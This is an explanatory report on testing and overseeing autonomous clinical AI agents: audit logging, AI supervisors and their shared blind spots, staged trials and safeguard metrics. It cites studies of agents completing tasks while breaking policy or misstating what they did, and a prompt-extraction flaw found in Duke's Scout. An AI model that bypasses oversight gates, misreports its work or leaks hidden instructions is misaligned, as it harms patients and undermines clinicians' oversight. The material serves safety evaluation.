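When doctors approve every case, they remember some of what happened. Once they no longer do, the log may be the only account of what the agent did. FHIR has two formats for these log entries. An AuditEvent records that something happened in a system, including a read or a refusal. A Provenance entry is attached to an item in the record and shows who made the item and what it was made from.

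A simplified pair of entries for one of Mrs. Keller's renewals could look like this:

```
AuditEvent
  action:    create order 5520
  time:      4 December 2026, 10:42
  outcome:   allowed
  agent:     heart-agent-2, software version 3.1
  agent:     her doctor, who signed the renewal protocol
  patient:   Mrs. Keller
  purpose:   treatment
  policy:    renewal rule, version 6
  entity:    consent record C-31 (an agent may renew her drugs)

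Provenance
  target:    order 5520
  activity:  renewal
  agent:     heart-agent-2, on behalf of her doctor
  sources:   order 4102; kidney and potassium results of 1 December
```

In both formats, "agent" means anyone or anything that took part, so the doctor is an agent too. The software version belongs in a separate Device entry that the log refers to. The clinic has to make sure someone updates that entry whenever the vendor changes the model.

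These fields let staff find every patient affected by the same problem. If version 6 of the renewal rule contained a mistake, staff can list each order it allowed. If the laboratory corrects a potassium result, staff can use the Provenance entries to find the orders that relied on the original value. With free-text notes such as "AI renewed medication per protocol", someone would have to open every record.

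The gate and the record system should write the log, and the agent should be unable to change it. Maiti's team took this precaution with its auditing agent. Software can compare the orders in the record system with the log each day. If an order by the agent has no matching entry, either logging failed or the agent can bypass the gate.

The agent's own explanation can be useful, but it may leave out what shaped the decision, so the clinic should also keep the tool calls and their results. Doctronic likewise has to log every decision point in its system for later review. But its agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to give patients their medical records. Mrs. Keller's usual doctor may need to know about a renewal more than the company's reviewers do, so a copy should go into the record her doctor reads.

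### Having one AI supervise another

People can review only part of a busy agent's work, so developers want other AI systems to monitor the rest. Doctronic plans to have a language model judge every patient conversation. ADVOCATE, the heart-failure programme of the US agency ARPA-H, is a much larger attempt. ARPA-H announced its contracts in September 2026, and everything below describes plans.

Three teams will build an agent that talks to patients:

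- Atman Health will combine a voice conversation with a clinical decision engine that selects the most useful questions.
- Tempus AI will extend its existing patient app with continuous monitoring and analyse a patient's data more deeply when they change.
- Updoc will separate the conversation from the authority to act. Clinicians will write a system of rules, and that system will check every proposed action against approved protocols before it runs.

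ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* aims for these agents to adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise autonomously. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, programme manager Haider Warraich, a cardiologist, wants an agent to do what a cardiologist could do by phone, such as increasing a drug's dose. Doing so with Mrs. Keller's diuretic would exceed the A2 limit that a cautious clinic would set. Updoc's design looks the most promising for such changes, because a fixed rule can block a higher dose when her kidney function is falling, regardless of what the conversation has suggested.

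Stanford University will build the supervisory agent, which Warraich considers the harder part. It will work in three stages that use progressively more computing power. The first filters for unusual cases, the second applies rules, and the third is an AI agent that researches a case in depth and gives reasons for each claim that people can inspect. The design saves money because the expensive stage doesn't need to examine every case.

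Staged review could also miss errors that look ordinary. If a specialist's letter stopped one of Mrs. Keller's drugs and the agent still renewed the drug at the usual dose, the renewal would not be unusual and might break no rule. If each stage passes on only the cases it flags, the renewal would never reach the third stage. Some randomly chosen cases should therefore go straight to the third stage.

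The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Duke University will test the agents in five health systems and at rural sites, and Kaiser Permanente plans shadow-mode and randomised trials. The teams building the patient-facing agents have 24 months from the award to submit their application to the FDA, which may refuse it. John Whyte, the head of the AMA, has warned that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

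#### When both make the same mistake

A supervisor helps less if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the agent. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 renewals, 20 of them wrong, and a supervisor catches 80% of errors in tests. If the supervisor does as well in practice, 4 errors remain. But if 10 of the 20 errors come from a cause that misleads both systems, the supervisor catches none of those and 8 of the other 10, so 12 remain instead of 4.

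A supervisor and the agent it checks can make the same errors because they run on the same model, or on models that learned the same outdated guideline. They may also both read a medication list that still shows a stopped drug as active, or follow the same badly written policy. Using a different company's model helps with errors that come from the model but doesn't correct a wrong medication list, so the supervisor should fetch its own evidence, including letters the agent never opened. Fixed rules and later lab results also help because they don't depend on a model's judgment.

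The identifier tests by Lee and colleagues give some support for using a different model as the judge, but the judges in those tests had a clear rule to apply, which a supervisor of real renewals will often lack. The Doctronic agreement does not require its AI judge to use a different model from the system it judges.

A supervisor also creates work for staff. If the one in this example wrongly flags 2% of the 980 correct renewals, staff get about 20 false alarms along with the 16 real errors. They can manage that for 1,000 renewals a week, but at 1,000 a day they have to investigate about 36 flags every day and will probably become less careful over the months.

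One AI can reasonably supervise another as an extra layer with limited powers. It should be able to block an action, call a person or send the action back for approval, but not to approve something a fixed rule has blocked or restore a permission staff have withdrawn. If the supervising AI stops working, renewals should go back to A2. People should also continue to review a random sample of the cases it passed, because errors that both systems miss will be among those cases.

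## Testing whether the safeguards work

Even if each safeguard for Mrs. Keller's agent passes its own test, a mistake could still get through when they all run together. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from care after surgery, in which an agent drafts advice to adjust a medication without alerting staff. Whether the advice is safe depends on how current the medication list and vital signs are, and on how well the agent, record software, nurses, physicians and pharmacy coordinate. Testing only the model or a single rule would miss problems with either. The clinic should test the parts first, because that is inexpensive, and then test the whole system under conditions increasingly close to real care.

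### Six stages of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Stop the launch if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit tests of rules | Whether a rule decides known requests correctly | Whether the clinic has the right rules | A forbidden call passes, or a required one fails |
| 2. Simulated cases | How the agent and the safeguards behave together | How often problems occur with real patients | A seriously harmful action gets past every safeguard |
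| 3. Replay of past cases | How often the rules would block real orders | How the agent or the staff would respond to a block | The rules miss a past incident they should have stopped, or block many sound orders |
| 4. Shadow mode | What the agent proposes for current patients | Whether reviewers catch errors, and whether delays do harm | The highest plausible rate of serious errors is above the limit in the safety case |
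| 5. Limited release | Whether staff can use the safeguards and stop the agent | Rare harm, and performance at full volume | Any stop condition set in advance occurs |
| 6. Randomised or stepped comparison | Whether a safeguard changes what happens to patients | Very rare harm | Patients fare clearly worse with the safeguard |

A *unit test* sends one rule an invented request and compares the decision with the right answer. Unit tests suit rules that read fields, such as a dose or a patient number, but can be badly misleading for rules that search text. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote detectors that looked for set phrases indicating a conflict, a missing fact or a danger sign. The detectors recognised all 30 trigger phrases in one test, then missed all 30 after the team reworded them to avoid the triggers. This shows why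 someone other than the rule's author should write the test phrases, though the deliberate rewording means the result can't tell us how often the detectors would miss real messages.

*Simulated cases* test the agent and its safeguards on invented patients. The main test by Zheng and colleagues is a good example because it changes one thing at a time. They wrote 40 healthcare situations and made five versions of each: one with complete information, and four in which a fact was missing, out of date, in conflict with another source, or late to arrive. The agent could answer, ask a question, decline, or hand the case to a person. The most accurate of the five small open models chose an acceptable action in 97% of the complete cases, but in only 78% of those with a conflict and 69% of those with a missing fact. It also failed to hand over 32% of the cases that needed a person. Only one author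 decided which actions were right, and today's leading models would probably do better, but the clinic can still use the method. It could write three versions of a case for Mrs. Keller: a routine renewal, the same renewal with a specialist's letter that stops the drug, and one in which that letter arrives only after the agent has begun.

*Replay* runs the rules over the clinic's own past orders. Past incidents are especially useful because the clinic already knows what it wanted to stop. But the record contains only the outcomes of what people did at the time. If a doctor refused a renewal last year, nobody knows how the patient would have fared with it. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a family of statistical methods that use past data to estimate how different decisions would have turned out. These methods require that clinicians sometimes made the choice in question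 for similar patients, so they are little help in evaluating an action that no one ever took.

Shadow mode, also called a silent trial, is the first stage of testing with current patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that these trials have received less attention than laboratory development or formal clinical studies. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reports that methods vary and that no formal guidance exists. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that the scoping review team wants international guidelines, partly because a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

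*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes this stage of a project in England's health service. Radiologists could not see the AI's output, so the team could measure its performance on real images without affecting anyone's care, and used the findings in a safety case. Hiding the output also removed any risk of automation bias or delay, which meant the project could not measure either of them.

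Shadow mode tests an agent's first action on a case much better than its later ones, a problem that doesn't arise with an X-ray reader. If the agent books Mrs. Keller's scan in shadow mode, no appointment exists, so the scanning clinic never replies and the agent never reaches the step of sending her records. Simulated replies can replace the missing ones, but tests of the later steps then belong to stage 2.

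A *limited release* lets the agent act for a few patients under close watch, with stop conditions set before the first patient. This stage can expose faults, but it may not show how much oversight wider use will need. Duke's record-search tool, Scout, had 213 users in its first group outside the trial. A security review during the limited launch found, among other faults, that an odd substitution of characters could extract more of the tool's hidden instructions than Duke intended. When Duke then opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts, weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 within two weeks, as Yeh and colleagues report. A tool that only searches records can handle such a jump if it has enough server capacity, but an agent whose orders need approval would also need about four times as many reviewers.

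The last stage is to compare results with and without the safeguard. A randomised trial assigns the safeguard to patients, doctors or clinics at random. In a stepped version, every clinic eventually gets the safeguard, but in random order, so each one provides data from before and after. This design is easier to accept when staff already believe the safeguard helps, but the analysis has to account for anything else that changed during the trial, including the agent.

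Even a large trial can miss a change in rare harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 0.2% to 0.1%, researchers would need about 23,500 renewals in each group. A clinic with 200 renewals a week would take four and a half years to collect enough for both groups. It should join with other clinics or measure a more common outcome, such as wrong actions of any severity that take effect.

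### Measuring the safeguards on 200 actions

Suppose the clinic tests its safeguards with 200 proposed actions, each of which would complete one task. Two clinicians have agreed that 160 of the actions should go ahead and 40 should not. A reviewer sees every action the gate lets through.

| What happened | Should go ahead | Should be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The gate blocked it | 8 | 24 |
| The reviewer stopped it | 4 | 6 |
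| It took effect and completed the task | 148 | 8 |
| It took effect and the task failed | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **160** | **40** |

The eight actions in the third row completed their tasks improperly. In one, an agent sent Mrs. Keller's records to the right clinic without her permission.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly allowed | Wrong actions that took effect, out of all wrong actions | 10 of 40 (25%) |
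| Wrongly blocked | Sound actions that the gate or reviewer stopped, out of all sound actions | 12 of 160 (7.5%) |
| Task success | Tasks completed by any means, out of all tasks | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Success with correct procedure | Tasks completed without breaking a rule, out of all tasks | 148 of 200 (74%) |
| Reviewer catch rate | Wrong actions that the reviewer stopped, out of those that reached her | 6 of 16 (38%) |
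| Time to stop | From a stop order until the last action takes effect | 4 minutes |

The time to stop comes from three drills during the test. After a nurse ordered a stop, the agent's last action took effect 5 seconds later in one drill, 20 seconds in another and 4 minutes in the third, when an order was already on its way to the pharmacy. The clinic should report the longest time, because reporting only the median of 20 seconds would leave out the one case that could have hurt somebody.

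These results look better when the clinic compares them with the alternatives. Suppose that without safeguards, 30 of the 40 wrong actions would have completed their tasks.

| Measure | Gate and reviewer | No safeguards | A gate that blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly allowed | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Wrongly blocked | 7.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Task success | 78% | 95% | 0% |
| Success with correct procedure | 74% | 80% | 0% |

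The agent without safeguards scores better on three of the four measures. It even has more successes with correct procedure, because the gate and reviewer held back 12 sound actions by the other agent. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% task success for a system that lets every wrong action through, or zero harmful orders allowed for a gate that blocks every order.

One way to combine the two kinds of error is to weight them. Zheng and colleagues counted a missed handover to a person as five times as bad as an unnecessary one. With that weight, the errors of the gate and reviewer add up to 62 (10 × 5 + 12), compared with 200 for no safeguards and 160 for the gate that blocks everything. Zheng and colleagues did not derive the weight of five from actual harm. This weighting would also count a wrong scan slot the same as a dangerous dose, so serious errors again need a separate count.

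The test set contains far more wrong actions than a clinic would normally see, so that there are enough to measure. The reviewer's catch rate of 6 out of 16 still comes from a small sample, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 61%. The high share of wrong actions also makes the stops look more accurate than they would be in normal use. In the test, 30 of the 42 stopped actions were wrong. If only 2% of actions are wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 proposals a day, the same error rates would stop 15 wrong actions and about 74 sound ones. About five out of six stops would then be mistaken, and staff could soon learn to override them.

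#### Success that hides a violation

In research on agents, the gap between how often they complete a task and how often they do so by the correct procedure is often much wider than four points. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reexamined how three models did on customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed policy, reported facts and rules accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed this stricter test, depending on the model and type of task.

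The stricter count also changed the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on 68% of the shop's tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 61%, but under the stricter count Mistral fell to 16% and Kimi to 27%. A buyer who looked only at the first figure would have picked Mistral, the worse of the two by the stricter count. GPT-5 did best by both counts, but it also judged the violations. People who checked a sample of its judgments agreed with about nine in ten. The shop's tasks are not health tasks, but BABA-Bench found the same kind of gap when agents arranged care for patients.

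Counting violations still requires judgment about which ones matter. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an older Claude model had 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, and 48 of them contained at least one procedural violation. But one common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the instructions but might harm nobody in a clinic. Mrs. Keller's clinic should decide before the test which rules are serious enough that breaking them turns a success into a failure.

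### Isolating the effect of a safeguard

If errors fall after a clinic installs a gate, the gate may not be the reason. The vendor may have improved the model that month, or the staff may have been more careful because someone was watching. To measure the gate's effect, the clinic has to run the same agent on comparable cases with and without the gate, keeping everything else the same.

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) describes a simulated test of safeguards in which five language models responded to clinical scenarios with and without five rule-based checks. When an output failed the checks and the software could not repair it, one version replaced it with a message referring the case to a clinician. The other version had no clinician to refer to, so the faulty output went to the user.

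With referral to a clinician, no model broke the safety rules in more than 6% of the outputs that users received. Without it, the rate ranged from zero to 50%, depending on the model. Much of the weaker models' apparent safety therefore depended on the assumption that a clinician would be available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could deliver over 99% of its outputs directly, while the checks withheld more than half of a small Qwen model's outputs. A hospital that tested the checks with a strong model and later switched to a cheaper one could overload its clinicians with referrals without seeing any change in the violation rate.

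The rules also did not measure whether the advice was good. In a larger test, with 2,935 scenarios based on real encounters at three hospital sites, Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of its outputs without the checks and in none of the outputs delivered with them. An emergency physician then read 50 of the results without knowing which ones the checks had allowed. The physician rated five of the 30 allowed outputs as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread lab result and an unsuitable drug. One reader and 30 outputs are too few to give a precise rate of harm (the plausible range is 7% to 34%). Wu and colleagues also found that all 20 withheld outputs lacked critical information, because the patient got only a message to consult a provider. Whether that is safe depends on how soon a provider answers, which a simulation can't show.

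#### Counting the harm from blocked care

The almost impossible-to-override alert in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* shows why a trial has to count this harm. The alert was meant to keep doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, where the trial took place, researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the existing intervention by pharmacists. After 57.2% of the new alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the pharmacist group.

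By that measure the alert worked very well. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients who got the alert had their treatment delayed. If the researchers had counted only the orders the alert prevented, they would have reported a clear success, and other hospitals might have adopted the alert.

Mrs. Keller's clinic could write a plan like this before it compares two versions of its gate:

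- *What differs.* One group of doctors has the current gate. The other has the same gate plus a model that reads recent letters for signs that a specialist stopped a drug. Switching the gate off entirely would be acceptable only in simulation or shadow mode.
- *What stays the same.* The agent's model, instructions and tools don't change during the trial. If the vendor has to replace the model, the clinic analyses the periods before and after separately.
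- *Who is in each group.* The clinic assigns doctors, not single renewals, at random. A doctor who saw the extra warnings on half of her cases might start to look for stopped drugs in the other half.
- *The main outcome.* Wrong renewals that take effect, as judged by clinicians who don't know which group a case came from.
- *Harm from the safeguard.* Days without a needed drug, emergency visits within 30 days, and hours of staff time.
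- *When to stop early.* One patient seriously harmed by a delay or a wrong renewal leads to an immediate review by people outside the project.

The extra model can also run in the first group, with its warnings recorded but hidden. The clinic can then compare only the cases that drew a warning, which is far more efficient than comparing thousands of routine renewals on which both versions agree. Hiding a warning about an immediate danger would be unethical, so the plan needs a rule for revealing such a warning to someone and for counting that case.

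### What health services have measured so far

*AI agents in clinical practice: an evidence map*, published by Xu and colleagues in July 2026, is the most direct survey of the evidence. Their searches covered research databases, company websites and news from July 2024 to 15 October 2025. They graded each agent from E0, for no peer-reviewed evaluation, to E3, for a randomised or similar trial that shows an effect on outcomes that matter to patients.

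| Tier | Evidence | Agents, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 (69%) |
| E1 | Early tests on data, in simulation or in observation | 9 (31%) |
| E2 | Prospective study of the effect on clinical work | 0 |
| E3 | Trial with outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

Even the E1 figure is somewhat generous. Only three of the nine seem to have listed evidence from working organisations, and that evidence consists of vendor or press reports of observations or pilots. The other six rest on simulations, benchmarks or laboratory research. The map also includes agents for drug discovery and billing as well as patient care. Xu and colleagues write that the tiers measure how developed an agent is, not whether it is ready for use.

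The second review, *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), looked for risks and rules instead of results. It searched four English and Chinese databases for work from January 2020 to 30 June 2025, found 1,239 records and included 58 sources. Only 12 (21%) concerned agents in the strict sense. Another 24 covered related tools such as chatbots, and 22 were about policy, law or ethics. Safety and reliability came up in 41 sources, and human oversight was a theme in four. These counts measure how many sources discussed a topic, not how often harm occurred. The review also does not sort its sources by whether the testing took place in real care.

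Li and colleagues also examined six cases, including an American sepsis predictor that did poorly in external tests, a British symptom-checking chatbot, and China's ban on automatically generated prescriptions. None provides direct evidence about an autonomous medical agent. The review proposes a governance framework, including human oversight and audit trails, that nobody has yet tested in a health service.

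Both searches ended before 2026. A further search of PubMed and arXiv on 6 December 2026 covered studies from that year that measured blocked actions, overrides, escalations or harm. It found only one prospective study in live care that counted how often human supervisors stepped in. The search left out news reports and trial registries, so it may have missed health services' unpublished results or trials under way.

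#### A hundred supervised conversations

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system at a Boston clinic. AMIE questioned 100 patients by text up to five days before an urgent care visit and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. It did not order or book anything. A physician watched every conversation live and had to interrupt it if there was an immediate concern about harm to anyone, the AI caused the patient significant distress, the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. The team paused after the first ten patients to check that this supervision worked.

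The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. They spoke up three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct the AI, which had referred to a past operation as upcoming. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, so other patients could well need more interruptions.

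The trial had no group without a supervisor, so it can't show what the supervision added. It also can't show that the supervisors noticed every problem. Assigning one physician to each conversation would be far too expensive for routine use. The next safeguard, having clinicians read the AI's transcript or summary before the visit, was less dependable. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to do so. Still, the design is worth copying as a careful way to begin with real patients.

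#### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

An earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, gives a rare estimate of how many errors clinicians catch in real care. It reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model had advised clinicians between July and September 2024. Physicians on the review panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 such recommendations ended up in the final notes. If each of those visits had about one harmful recommendation, clinicians kept out only about 42% of them. This is close to the one-third that doctors caught in the simulation with planted errors.

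The same tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's first notes in 118 visits. A study needs to count both these corrections and the 67 errors to capture the tool's benefits and its harmful advice. Neither figure measures what happened to the patients. The later randomised trial in Kenya by Agweyu and colleagues followed patients, but it compared care with and without the AI, rather than an AI with and without a safeguard.

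Published results from Utah's renewal pilot show how often doctors agree with its AI, but so far they cover only the phase in which doctors approve every case. ADVOCATE's planned trials could provide better evidence on agents that change treatment, particularly if they also randomise the supervisory agent. What hospitals do after a launch is also poorly documented. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that call for clear ownership, feedback and a way to retire a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations do any of this.
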